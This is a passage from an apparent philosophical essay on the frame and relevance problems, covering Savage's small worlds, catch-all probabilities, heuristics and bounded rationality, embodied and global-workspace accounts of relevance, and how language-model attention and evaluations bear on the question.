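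Savage also found a subtler error. Suppose Jones thinks sun and rain are equally likely this summer, and that winning a convertible would be worth 9 to him if it is sunny and 3 if it rains. A ticket that wins the car if it is sunny is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to him. A ticket in an ordinary lottery for the car, with a 75% chance of winning, is worth 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, since the car is worth 6 on average. An observer who recorded the prize simply as "a convertible" would notice that Jones is indifferent between the tickets and conclude that he thinks sun is 75% likely.

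Savage called a small world of this sort a pseudo-microcosm. All the choices in it may satisfy his rules of consistency, yet imply the wrong probabilities. To avoid the error, the difference in value between two prizes must be the same on average whatever event decides who wins. This is usually true of numbers drawn from a drum, which don't affect how much anyone enjoys a car. Savage could not explain in general how we know when it is true, and conceded that checking it seems to mean taking the grand world "much too seriously". He thought people were unlikely to be fooled by a pseudo-microcosm, but regarded the lack of a practical test as "ground for caution".

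The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction between small and large worlds with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them.

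Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986) treats small worlds as frameworks that people construct. An expected-value calculation is then an argument by analogy between a real decision and a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. This seems a sensible view of Jones's calculation. A gambler at roulette can list every outcome because the rules define them, just as a puzzle solver can ignore bridges, but Jones has no such rules. How much his calculation is worth therefore depends on how closely buying a car resembles roulette.

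### Something else

If a model might be leaving something out, an obvious remedy is to add a possibility called "something else". The philosopher Abner Shimony named this a catch-all in 1970. The probabilities in a model have to add up to 1, so a catch-all at least leaves some of that total for unknown possibilities.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, discusses a person who is given a wrapped book. They think it is a novel or a collection of poems, and have never heard of short stories. To use invented numbers, suppose they give a novel a probability of 0.5, poems 0.3 and something else 0.2. They then notice that the parcel is thin, which they consider 0.2 likely if the book is a novel and 0.8 likely if it is poems.

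The evidence makes poems 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for a novel, so poems are now 2.4 times as likely, whatever the alternative may be. The probability that it is poems is harder to work out. It depends on how likely a thin parcel would be if the book were something else, and the person has no idea what else it could be. If that unknown probability is x, then

P(poems, given a thin parcel) = 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.10 + 0.2x)

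This comes to 71% if x is 0 and 44% if x is 1. The person can compare the named possibilities exactly, but can only give a range for how likely any one of them is. Even the range depends on the 0.2 they assigned to the catch-all at the start.

Many philosophers therefore consider catch-alls useless. Wesley Salmon wrote of their "utter intractability". Shimony proposed that investigators mark out an area for each investigation and calculate probabilities only within it, much like Savage's use of small worlds.

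De Canson argues that one can know something about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. For example, if the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book may well be neither a novel nor poems. Someone who knows nothing about physics would also find it just as hard to assign probabilities to two named theories as to "neither of these", so the difficulty isn't peculiar to catch-alls.

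This is a good reply to the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable probability. The evidence in such cases is about the source of the surprise, such as the friend's taste or the record of earlier theories, and may be weak or strong.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford collected evidence of this kind in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence available at the time well. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including those of Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. If scientists have often overlooked good alternatives, today's scientists are probably overlooking some too.

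His argument is a reason to give the catch-all a substantial probability when the question is whether a fundamental theory is true. It is too imprecise to yield a figure for that probability, and it is less worrying for someone who only wants a prediction. Astronomers before Einstein had not conceived of general relativity, but their predictions of Mercury's orbit were very nearly right.

When the surprises come from repeated events, statisticians can sometimes estimate how likely the next one is. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose engineers have recorded 1,000 breakdowns, including 30 that were each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next breakdown will be of a new kind is about 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. The method works only if future breakdowns come from the same source as past ones, and it doesn't estimate how serious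 a new kind would be.

A decision depends on that too. In Jones's first calculation, the convertible was ahead by 5 to 4. Suppose he now reserves a probability of 0.05 for things he hasn't thought of, and his figures hold in all other cases. If d is how much better the convertible would be than the sedan, on average, when something unforeseen happens, its overall advantage is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × d

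This is positive as long as d is above −19. Jones could reasonably doubt that any surprise would make a convertible that much worse than a sedan. Someone choosing between two drugs or two dams would have more trouble finding such a limit.

### Expecting to be surprised

People eventually think of some of the things they had left out. A theory of growing awareness is about how their probabilities should change when that happens. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, distinguish two ways awareness can grow. Jones refined a possibility when he divided the holiday into two cases. A tenant who had considered only whether the landlord will raise the rent expands the set of possibilities when they realise that the landlord might sell the flat.

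In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for such changes that keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If the tenant first gave a higher rent a probability of 0.6 and the same or a lower rent 0.4, then giving a sale 0.2 reduces these to 0.48 and 0.32, still in the ratio of 3 to 2. The rule determines how to divide the remaining 0.8, but not the probability of a sale.

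Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails when the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Suppose you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than that they are just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair should now seem less likely relative to warm friendship, because warm friends planning a party would also have a reason to lie to you. Steele and Stefánsson grant that the rule may be defensible in the restricted kinds of model its supporters proposed it for. But someone who hasn't yet thought of the party can't know whether it will be an exception, so they can't rely on their present ratios to stay the same when they next think of a new possibility.

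People can still anticipate that they will have new ideas. Steele and Stefánsson think it makes little sense to ask someone to imagine every other way the world might be, but they allow a more modest catch-all that stands for whatever the person suspects they have left out. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) model a person as having a probability of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for consequences that nobody can yet describe and that may not exist.

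These numbers represent the attitudes behind the person's choices. Someone who pays a great deal to avoid unfamiliar technology must either consider surprises likely or expect them to be bad. The numbers allow a consistent discussion of such choices, but a reckless person and a timid one could both satisfy the theory. To find out which is nearer the truth, one has to look at how surprises have turned out in similar cases.

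Australia's attempts to control pests include a few such cases. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist in the 1920s who wonders whether to release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might also eat native plants. The moth did eat the cactus, and the scheme was a great success. In 1935 the authorities in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging the sugar cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles, and they poisoned native animals that tried to eat them. Anyone in Queensland who later proposed importing another species had good reason to expect a surprise, and some idea of how much harm it could do. But they could not have worked out from the toads what the next species would do.

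## Heuristics and bounded rationality as a reply

People who release a moth or buy a car act without knowing everything that might matter, and the results are rarely terrible. Psychologists and economists who study bounded rationality, which means reasoning well with limited time, information and brainpower, think Fodor tried to explain how people perform a task that nobody performs. On their view, people consult a small part of what they know, stop early and do well enough.

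Being more thorough is often impossible. Philosophers have traditionally held, for example, that people should check a new belief for consistency with all their other beliefs before accepting it. In *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, Peter Carruthers (2008) repeats Christopher Cherniak's calculation of how long this would take with a truth table, which has a line for every way the beliefs could be true or false. A table for 138 beliefs has 2^138 lines. A computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would still be working after 20 billion years. Quicker methods exist, but no known method is quick in every case, and people have far more than 138 beliefs.

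### Good enough

Herbert Simon called the alternative satisficing. Someone who satisfices sets a standard, which Simon called an aspiration level, then looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that meets it.

One of Simon's examples was selling a house. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the seller receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and that each week of waiting costs the seller £1,000.

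| Lowest offer the seller will take | Average wait | Average price | Average price minus cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| £250,000 | 2 weeks | £275,000 | £273,000 |
| £280,000 | 5 weeks | £290,000 | £285,000 |
| £295,000 | 20 weeks | £297,500 | £277,500 |

The fussiest seller gets the best price but loses more by waiting than the higher price brings in. A seller who knew how likely each offer was could calculate the best minimum price to set. Real sellers rarely know this, but Simon thought they could manage by adjusting their minimum as they went along, raising it if good offers came easily and lowering it if none came.

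Chow objects that this tells us when to stop but not where the standard comes from or how we know we have met it. A seller can compare two prices, but it is much harder to tell whether you have thought of enough considerations, because you have nothing to compare them with. Price may also be the wrong thing for the seller to look at, for example if the highest bidder cannot get a mortgage.

### Take-the-best

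The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have described a collection of simple heuristics that they call the adaptive toolbox. The best known is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996. They tested it by using it to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants.

The heuristic uses cues, which are features that tend to go with a large population. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when only one of the two cities has it. Being the national capital had a validity of 100%, hosting trade fairs 91%, and having a football team in the top division 87%. The procedure is as follows:

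1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one.
2. If you have heard of both, look up the cue with the highest validity.
3. If one city has that feature and the other doesn't, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise, go to the cue with the next highest validity and repeat.
5. If you run out of cues, guess.

Suppose neither city is the capital, both host trade fairs, and only one has a top football team. You choose the city with the team without asking whether the other has a university, a fast train service or anything else on the list. Your answer would be the same even if all the remaining cues favoured the other city.

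This method seems likely to make mistakes, so in 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue and adds up the results. They used 20 sets of real data on subjects such as school drop-out rates, house prices and professors' salaries. In each set, they fitted both methods to a random half of the cases, then tested how well each predicted which of two cases scored higher, both in that half and in the other half.

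| Method | Cues consulted per comparison | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did better on the cases it had learned from because it adjusts the weight of every cue to fit them. Some of those adjustments fit accidents in the data, which don't recur in new cases. Take-the-best learns only an order for the cues and which way each one points, so it is less likely to fit such accidents.

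Ignoring cues can also be harmless. If four cues should have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7, so they can never outweigh the first. Someone who stops at the first cue that separates the cities will give the same answers as someone who adds up all four.

The comparison is good evidence that using less information need not make people less accurate. It doesn't show that simple methods are generally better, since the difference on new cases was only three percentage points. The researchers also reduced each cue to a yes or a no, discarding details that regression could have used. Chow adds that Gigerenzer's heuristics work best for choices between two fairly unfamiliar things, but people make many decisions about things they know well.

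A more important limitation for Fodor's question is that someone had already gone through everything known about cities, houses or professors and chosen about eight cues for each data set. Take-the-best is a way of using a list of relevant facts, and both methods in the comparison started with the same list. Someone using take-the-best will still choose a city because of its football team even if the authorities evacuated the city last month, since evacuation is not on the list.

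### Effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson have a theory of how things come to people's attention. They hold that information is relevant to a person when it combines with what the person already believes to produce a worthwhile effect, such as a new conclusion or the correction of a mistake. Other things being equal, information is more relevant the greater its effect and the less effort it takes to process.

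In one of their examples, Mary dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. She rings her host to ask what is for dinner, and the host could truthfully give any of three answers:

- There will be meat.
- There will be chicken.
- Either there will be chicken, or 7² − 3 is not 46.

The answer "chicken" is more relevant to Mary than "meat", because she can draw every conclusion from it that she could draw from "meat", and can also conclude that the dinner would make her ill. It is also more relevant than the answer with the sum in it, which has the same consequences, since 7² − 3 is 46, but requires her to do some arithmetic to find them.

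Sperber and Wilson think evolution has shaped attention and memory so that they tend to supply information with a large effect for little effort. People follow the easiest line of thought first and stop when they have learned enough to justify the effort. They don't have to assign numbers to effect and effort or survey everything they know.

This is a plausible account of why people think of some things and not others. But because effort counts against relevance, a fact can matter a lot and still have little relevance in this sense. Suppose you are allergic to peanuts, and a jar of sauce has a peanut warning in a language you can't read. Finding a translator would take so much effort that the warning has little relevance for you, although it matters more than anything else about your dinner.

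Chow calls the other kind of relevance objective. A fact is objectively relevant to an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the fact been different, whether or not anybody knows this. Sperber and Wilson could fairly reply that they are explaining how people think, and that people can't respond to a warning they haven't understood. But someone who has to certify the sauce as safe needs to know about the peanuts, however hard the label is to read.

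### Frugal without being encapsulated

Fodor had another reason to think that ordinary computation could not explain how people use all their beliefs. A program that might draw on any belief seems to need instructions for using each belief and each combination of beliefs. A person with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Encapsulated systems avoid this problem, so Fodor concluded that computation can explain perception and language, but probably not thinking.

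Carruthers once accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion. *On Fodor's Problem* argued that thinking must be a computation of some sort, so the mind must consist largely of encapsulated modules. Otherwise it would face "an unmanageable combinatorial explosion".

The work on simple heuristics undermines the premise that both of them relied on. Imagine a woman who lives in a cell with fifty books, and a man who can use a library of a million books but borrows no more than fifty at a time. Both have at most fifty books to read at any time, but only the woman's reading is encapsulated, because there are books she can never consult. The man's reading is frugal, since he uses little information on any one occasion, but that information could come from any book in the library.

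Richard Samuels (2005), in *The complexity of cognition*, argued that tractable computation (computation that finishes in a reasonable time) requires only this kind of frugality. Carruthers came to agree, and in *Massively Modular Models of Mind* he still holds that the mind consists of modules but no longer requires them to be encapsulated. Other researchers used heuristics to defend Fodor's picture of the mind, which has modules for perception and an unencapsulated central system for thought. Mata (2004), in *How the Central System Works?*, suggested that the central system relies heavily on fast and frugal heuristics.

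Carruthers and Samuels are right that a mind can have access to all its beliefs without examining them all. This removes Fodor's reason for thinking that such a mind would be too slow, but the mind still has to select the right few beliefs to examine.

### Choosing a heuristic

Fodor's first reply, in 2000, was that a mind with many heuristics has to choose between them. For example, take-the-best with a list of cues about cities is no use for deciding whether to trust a stranger. Which heuristic suits a problem may depend on anything the person believes, so the choice raises the relevance problem again. If the person uses another heuristic to make the choice, they first have to choose that one, and so on.

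In 2008 Fodor objected to the sleeping dog strategy, in which a system revises only the beliefs that its rules connect with an event. To use the strategy, a system has to sort events into kinds, and he argued that nobody can do this sensibly without already knowing what is relevant. For instance, a programmer would treat telephone calls at three in the morning as a separate kind of event only after realising that the time matters.

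Chow thinks both arguments fail because a simple cue can trigger a heuristic without anyone choosing it. A frog will snap at a small dark thing moving nearby without considering which heuristic is appropriate or deciding what kind of situation it is in. Some human heuristics may work like this, and others may be part of how the mind operates, so that people use them without selecting them.

This ends the regress but allows occasional mistakes. A frog will also snap at a pellet that someone drags past it. Such mistakes don't count against heuristics, since nobody claims that heuristics always work. Fodor's arguments therefore don't prove that a mind can't run on heuristics, although they leave open why the cues that trigger them should be good ones. Stephens, who defends Carruthers's model, worries that Carruthers relies on "context" to explain how people retrieve the right memories, and so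 may assume what he needs to explain.

### Filling the toolbox

The usual explanation of why heuristics work is that evolution, culture and learning have matched them to people's surroundings. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) asked how hard it would be to find such a match.

They described an environment by listing events, situations in which each event is either present or absent, and the actions that would be satisfactory in each situation. A heuristic is a short series of questions, each with an action attached, such as "Is the person smiling? If so, trust them", followed by a default action if every answer is no. A toolbox is a set of heuristics plus another short series of questions that selects one of them. Its score is the proportion of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action. In their toy example, with two situations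 about whom to trust and two about who will win a tennis match, the toolbox succeeds in one situation of each kind and scores 0.5.

It is easy to score a toolbox but hard to find one with a good score. By one count, an environment with 40 events and 10 actions allows about 6 × 10^86 toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. That number alone doesn't show that the search must be slow, because alphabetical order lets you find a word in a dictionary without reading every page. It matters whether toolboxes have a similar order that would make the search quick.

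Rich and colleagues proved that they don't, in the sense that the problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 60, a computer doing a million steps a second would finish a method that takes 60³ steps in under a quarter of a second, but a method that takes 2^60 steps would need over 36,000 years.

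The problem remains NP-hard under several assumptions that ought to make it easier:

- The toolbox needs only a modest score, as long as the required score is above zero.
- Somebody has promised that a good enough toolbox exists.
- The environment changes by one event, situation or action at a time, and the search starts from a toolbox that was good enough before the change.

In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to other theories that make thinking easy by leaving the hard work to evolution. They proved that finding a good set of encapsulated modules is also NP-hard. A mind that always maximised expected utility would be comparatively easy to specify, because a short program could examine every action and choose the best, but the program would take far too long to run. Heuristics make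 thinking quick, but somebody or something has to find good ones.

These results apply to methods that have to succeed in every possible environment, but evolution had to succeed only in ours. Sudoku is NP-hard too if the grids can be any size, yet people solve the puzzles in newspapers. Rich and colleagues go too far when they conclude that we would not expect evolution to produce a good toolbox, since our environment may be one of the easier ones. They raise this possibility themselves in their 2020 paper, suggesting that the world may be "friendly" in that it tends to present solvable tasks.

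If the world is friendly in this way, people can learn that only by investigating it. The same is true of whether each heuristic works. Take-the-best did well because of how the cues in those 20 data sets were related, and someone who wants to rely on it elsewhere needs evidence that the cues there are related similarly.

The definition of a toolbox's score also covers only the listed situations, described only by the listed events. A toolbox could therefore score a perfect 1 and still fail the first time something unlisted mattered.

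Appealing to heuristics can also make a theory of the mind sound more successful than it is. Some cognitive scientists propose that people compute something, discover that nobody could compute it in a reasonable time, and then add that people use heuristics. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, call such explanations "dysfunctional" and recommend changing the theory of what people compute. This is good advice for theories of relevance. If people use a quick procedure that sometimes misses relevant facts, theorists should claim only that people find some of them.

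### How many causes to consider

One way to follow that advice is to ask how much a sensible reasoner would leave out. Thomas Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, treat this as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. They start with a full model, which contains every variable that might matter and the probabilities that connect them. A reasoner can drop some of the variables and use the smaller model that remains. The best small model is the one that minimises

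(information lost by using the small model) + (cost of using it)

They measure the lost information in bits, using a standard formula for how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty might be a fixed amount for each variable.

In one of Icard and Goodman's examples, air pressure is either high or low, and there is a 90% chance that it will be the same tomorrow as today. You can't observe the pressure directly, but the sky indicates it correctly 80% of the time. In principle, the sky on every past day is evidence about tomorrow's weather, so the full model is infinite. But old evidence adds very little. The chance that the pressure is the same as it was n days earlier is (1 + 0.8^n) ÷ 2, which is 90% after one day, 66% after five and 51% after twenty. When they applied a penalty of 0.02 bits for each day in the model, the best number of days was between one and three, however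 persistent they made the weather.

In another example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves. Does she have her bicycle with her? She may be going cycling, in which case she has it, or she may have lost her ordinary gloves. Suppose that each explanation has a probability of 0.5, that either would certainly make her wear cycling gloves, and that she has a 5% chance of wearing the gloves, or having the bicycle, for no particular reason. The full model gives a 67% probability that she has the bicycle. If you forget that she may have lost her other gloves, you will put it at 95%.

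How much this matters depends on what you use the answer for. If you only have to say whether she has the bicycle, you should say yes in both cases, and you will be right 67% of the time. Icard and Goodman also consider someone who guesses by imagining a single case, saying yes as often as the model makes yes probable. To one more decimal place, the full model makes yes 67.3% probable and the small model 95.5%. With the full model, this person is right with probability

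0.673 × 0.673 + 0.327 × 0.327 = 0.56

With the small model, the person says yes more often and is right with probability

0.673 × 0.955 + 0.327 × 0.045 = 0.66

So this person does better by forgetting about the lost gloves. But somebody who trusted the 95% figure might risk £9 to win £1 by betting that Mary has her bicycle, and would lose more than £2 on average.

The model fits some of what psychologists have observed. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people tend to ignore alternative causes when they predict an effect from a cause, but not when they diagnose a cause from an effect. Icard and Goodman calculate that ignoring an alternative loses 0.36 bits on average in prediction, and 0.92 or 1.74 bits in diagnosis, depending on how often the effect happens for no listed reason. People therefore seem to ignore alternatives where doing so does less harm. This explanation requires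 that they reason fairly precisely, because for someone who guesses from a single imagined case, ignoring alternatives does more harm in prediction than in diagnosis. Fernbach and Bob Rehder also found that people still ignore alternatives in some cases where this leads to a serious mistake.

This account of what a limited reasoner ought to leave out is more exact than "good enough". But calculating how much information a small model loses requires comparing it with the full model. Icard and Goodman say that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view and doesn't explain how the mind picks the right variables at the time. A person who had the full model for comparison would no longer need the small one. If nobody knows that people sometimes lose their gloves, the full model won't contain that possibility either, so the calculated loss from ignoring it will be zero.

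### Good enough for whom?

Chow concludes that heuristics can explain how people keep their thinking short, but not why the few things they consider tend to be the right ones. Defenders of heuristics often point to computer programs that use them successfully. Chow replies that the programmers had already worked out which information was relevant to each task, as the researchers did when they chose cues for German cities.

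Chow's own explanation of why heuristics work for people is that human memory is well organised. Suppose someone is looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a bookcase with hundreds of books. If the books are ordered by author, they can go straight to Conan Doyle. If the books are arranged by genre, they can see *Pride and Prejudice*, move along, see *Murder on the Orient Express* and know they are close. If the books are in no order, no search method will do much better than luck. On this account, people store related things together in memory, and what they store reflects how things are related in the world. Chow admits that nobody understands in detail how memory does this.

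Even a perfectly organised bookcase has limits. Someone who wants to know how good a detective Sherlock Holmes was might also need a biography of Conan Doyle or a book on how real detectives work. They can't tell from the arrangement of the shelves when they have read enough, and they can't use it to find a book they don't own.

Fodor thought people must take everything relevant into account, because they get on so well in the world ("witness our not all being dead"). Chow replies that people survive by noticing enough of what matters, and that they are often wrong or surprised. He accepts Fodor's point that only a review of all one's beliefs could guarantee that no relevant belief had been missed, but he denies that people ever carry out such a review or need to. So psychologists don't have to explain how people could do it.

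This seems the right answer to Fodor's despair about psychology. Chow makes an exception for science, philosophy and other high-stakes reasoning. People raise their standards in these cases, because what memory happens to supply may no longer be good enough. This is why such work is slow, takes many people and still sometimes goes wrong.

Samuels gave the shortest version of the reply. Fodor had argued that the only guaranteed way for a computer to judge how simple a belief is, or how little it disturbs other beliefs, is to consult all the other beliefs. Samuels answered that "guarantees are beside the point", since we have no reason to suppose that people always judge these things correctly. They may well fail just when a computer would, because the judgement would require consulting too many beliefs at once. If so, their mistakes are evidence for the theory that thinking is computation.

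Samuels can give up guarantees because he is explaining how fallible people think. Someone who has promised that a list leaves out nothing relevant has offered a guarantee, so they can't answer an objection by saying that guarantees don't matter.

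## Relevance that is learned or embodied instead of listed

Most heuristics that psychologists have described work on facts somebody has already picked out. Dreyfus thought it was a mistake to start from facts at all. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that skilled people usually respond to a situation without consulting a description of it. If they are right, people in everyday life have no list of beliefs to search, and Fodor was asking how people carry out a search they rarely make.

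### Responding to what a situation calls for

Dreyfus gives the example of an experienced teacher who ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows without first forming a belief about them. Dreyfus says that the windows "solicit" the teacher to open them. The teacher also takes for granted that writing on the board doesn't affect the windows, even if the words are "open windows". On this account, experience has changed how the room looks to the teacher, so that whatever mattered before now stands out.

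People also switch smoothly between activities. In *Context-switching and responsiveness to real relevance*, Rietveld describes typing at a laptop with an apple and a glass of water nearby, and sometimes eating or drinking without deciding to.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, separates the problem of responding to what matters within a context from that of switching contexts when circumstances change. Within a context, a special-purpose mechanism may be enough. A female cricket, for example, finds a mate by walking towards his song, and her ears detect direction well only for sounds of roughly the song's pitch. She doesn't have to classify other sounds as irrelevant, because the mechanism hardly responds to them. But this mechanism is as encapsulated as the blink reflex, so she would also walk towards a predator that imitated the song.

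Wheeler proposes that a system switches contexts through many parts that continuously influence one another, so that a change in any of them can reorganise the whole. This would explain how anything could become relevant, but not why the system would usually reorganise itself in a helpful way.

Engineers built robots along these lines in the 1980s. Rodney Brooks at MIT designed robots that kept checking their sensors instead of storing a description of their surroundings. He claimed that they could handle the frame problem because they had no description to go out of date. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. When a block comes close, a rule makes the program kick it, whichever block it is.

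Dreyfus sympathised with both projects but thought that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". Brooks's robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, and Agre had decided beforehand what could matter in the game. Neither system learned. I think Dreyfus was right, because the designers had built the list of relevant facts into the sensors and the rules. If Dennett's robot had no sensor for bombs, it would still pull the wagon out of the room and explode, even though it had no outdated beliefs about the bomb.

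Dreyfus preferred a theory that the neuroscientist Walter Freeman based on experiments with rabbits. Each time a rabbit sniffs, activity across its olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that handles smells, settles afresh into one of several patterns, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of one of several bowls. The pattern depends on what such smells have meant to the rabbit before, such as food. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift slightly.

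This account plausibly explains how a rabbit could recognise food without consulting facts about carrots. It doesn't easily explain how someone betting on a horse realises that the jockey's quarrel with the owner matters. Dreyfus suggests that situations that were relevant in the past attract our attention from the edge of our experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he doesn't explain how people then work out what is relevant. Cappuccio and Wheeler also doubt that an account without mental representations can adequately explain the background understanding that skilled action relies on.

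Another difficulty is that some facts matter for the first time. The Comet's makers had never seen a strength test make a later fatigue test misleading, so nothing in their experience would have drawn their attention to the strength test.

### Many specialists and one workspace

Dennett's robots examine their facts one at a time. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, argue that the problem looks hopeless largely because people imagine a single process that has to do all the searching. They propose a different design, based on Baars's theory of consciousness. One version works like this:

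1. Many specialist processes run at the same time, each dealing with its own kind of information.
2. Each process gives itself a score for how relevant its information is to the present situation.
3. The process with the highest score puts its information into a shared "global workspace".
4. The workspace broadcasts that information to all the specialists, which respond to it and compete again.

Suppose you are looking at an inkblot that resembles an elephant. A single process might check for a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In the proposed design, a process that is always checking for elephant shapes responds strongly and the idea of an elephant enters the workspace, so no process has to consider and reject everything else.

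The design deals well with Fodor's complaint that a mind has too many beliefs to search. Shanahan and Baars point to MAC/FAC, a computer model of analogy that quickly and crudely compares the present situation with every stored one, then examines the best candidates carefully. With enough parallel processors, the search time doesn't grow with the number of stored situations.

Brain scans support part of the theory. When experimenters flash a word so that people don't consciously see it, the word activates only areas that process written words. When people do see the word, activity spreads much more widely. This is evidence that the brain broadcasts what we are conscious of, but not that the most relevant information wins the competition.

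That depends on the scores, and the relevance problem returns when we ask how a specialist could calculate its own score. A process that detects elephants can do this fairly easily, because the shape is either there or it isn't. It is harder when facts matter only in combination, as when the question is whether the two coins match. If one specialist stores how the first coin landed and another stores how the second landed, both should give themselves a score of zero, so neither fact enters the workspace, although together they would answer the question. A designer could let in facts with low scores, but most of those would be useless.

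### Is relevance beyond computation?

In 2012, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues proposed explaining how minds come to treat things as relevant, a process they called relevance realization, instead of looking for a theory of relevance itself. Relevant things have nothing in common except that they are relevant, just as no single trait makes every well-adapted animal well adapted. Natural selection can still explain how animals become adapted, and Vervaeke and colleagues wanted a similar explanation of relevance realization. They suggested that minds continually rebalance competing demands, such as using what already works and exploring alternatives.

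*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the theory's claims that relevance depends on the task and that people discover what is relevant through continued interaction with their surroundings. What they learn changes what they attend to, which affects what they learn next.

In 2024 Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and others argued that no algorithm can fully capture this process. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, stated in fixed symbols, before it can start. Living things meet ill-defined problems and have to turn them into well-defined ones to keep themselves alive. In Savage's terms, an organism starts in a large world and has to construct from it the kind of small world an algorithm works in.

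I doubt that this shows a limit on what computers can do. Programmers fix the basic symbols that a program receives, but a program that learns can form its own categories from them. Evolution likewise fixed which wavelengths of light our eyes can detect, yet people still form new concepts. Even if no algorithm fully captures the process, one might capture most of it. Weather forecasts are useful although no program fully captures the weather. To show that a computer could not even approximate what an organism does, we would need to find a physical process in organisms that no computer can approximate, and the difference between well-defined and ill-defined problems is not evidence of one.

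The claim may instead be that nothing matters *to* a computer, because it has no life to lose. Even if so, a computer might still be able to find what matters to someone else, just as a librarian with no interest in tax can find you the right book about it.

Dreyfus thought that to respond to what is significant for people, a machine would need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He saw no chance of anyone building one. Language models are a good test of his view because they learn mainly from text.

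### How a language model weighs its context

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier word should affect the prediction. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The model turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query of the current word with the keys of the words so far, which gives each of them a score.
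3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights and uses the result in its prediction.

If the score of word *i* is sᵢ, then

weight of word *i* = e^sᵢ ÷ (sum of e^s over all the words)

Suppose a model has to continue "The bomb is on the wagon, so the robot should leave the". If we invent scores of 2 for "wagon", 1 for "bomb" and 0 for "robot", and ignore the other words, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Information about the wagon therefore contributes most to the prediction.

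A real model has many layers and calculates many sets of weights in each. Later layers work on information that earlier layers have combined, so two facts that matter only together, like the results of the coin tosses, can still affect the answer. A large weight doesn't prove that a word matters, since the information from that word may make little difference to the prediction.

In the standard design, every earlier word has a weight above zero, so any of them can affect the prediction, and nobody gives the model a list of relevant ones. For a text of 100,000 words, each set of weights requires about five billion comparisons between pairs of words, which modern computers can manage. These models do something close to searching all the text they are given, whereas Fodor thought that no mind could feasibly search everything it believed.

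Training sets the numbers that produce the scores. The computer hides a word in a text, the model gives a probability for each possible word, and the computer adjusts the model to make the hidden word more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave the hidden word. The penalty is 0.69 if q was 50% and 0.11 if q was 90%.

*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) compares this training to the experimental method, in which an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time to see whether it affects the result. A huge collection of texts varies enough that a model can learn which words make a difference to what follows and which don't.

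If Pietsch is right, a language model bases its judgements of irrelevance on evidence, which is what isotropy requires. A model may learn from millions of stories that the colour of a wall doesn't affect whether a robot can leave the room, but it could not learn this way whether a circumstance matters if that circumstance never varied in the texts or nobody had written about it.

### Tests of language models

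Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave language models a version of the frame problem. Oka asked them to imagine working as a city guide and to say which of ten facts affected the route to the library. The facts included a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment and train delays at the station. Oka then added that the path near the café was closed and that the visitor wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards, which made the train delays relevant.

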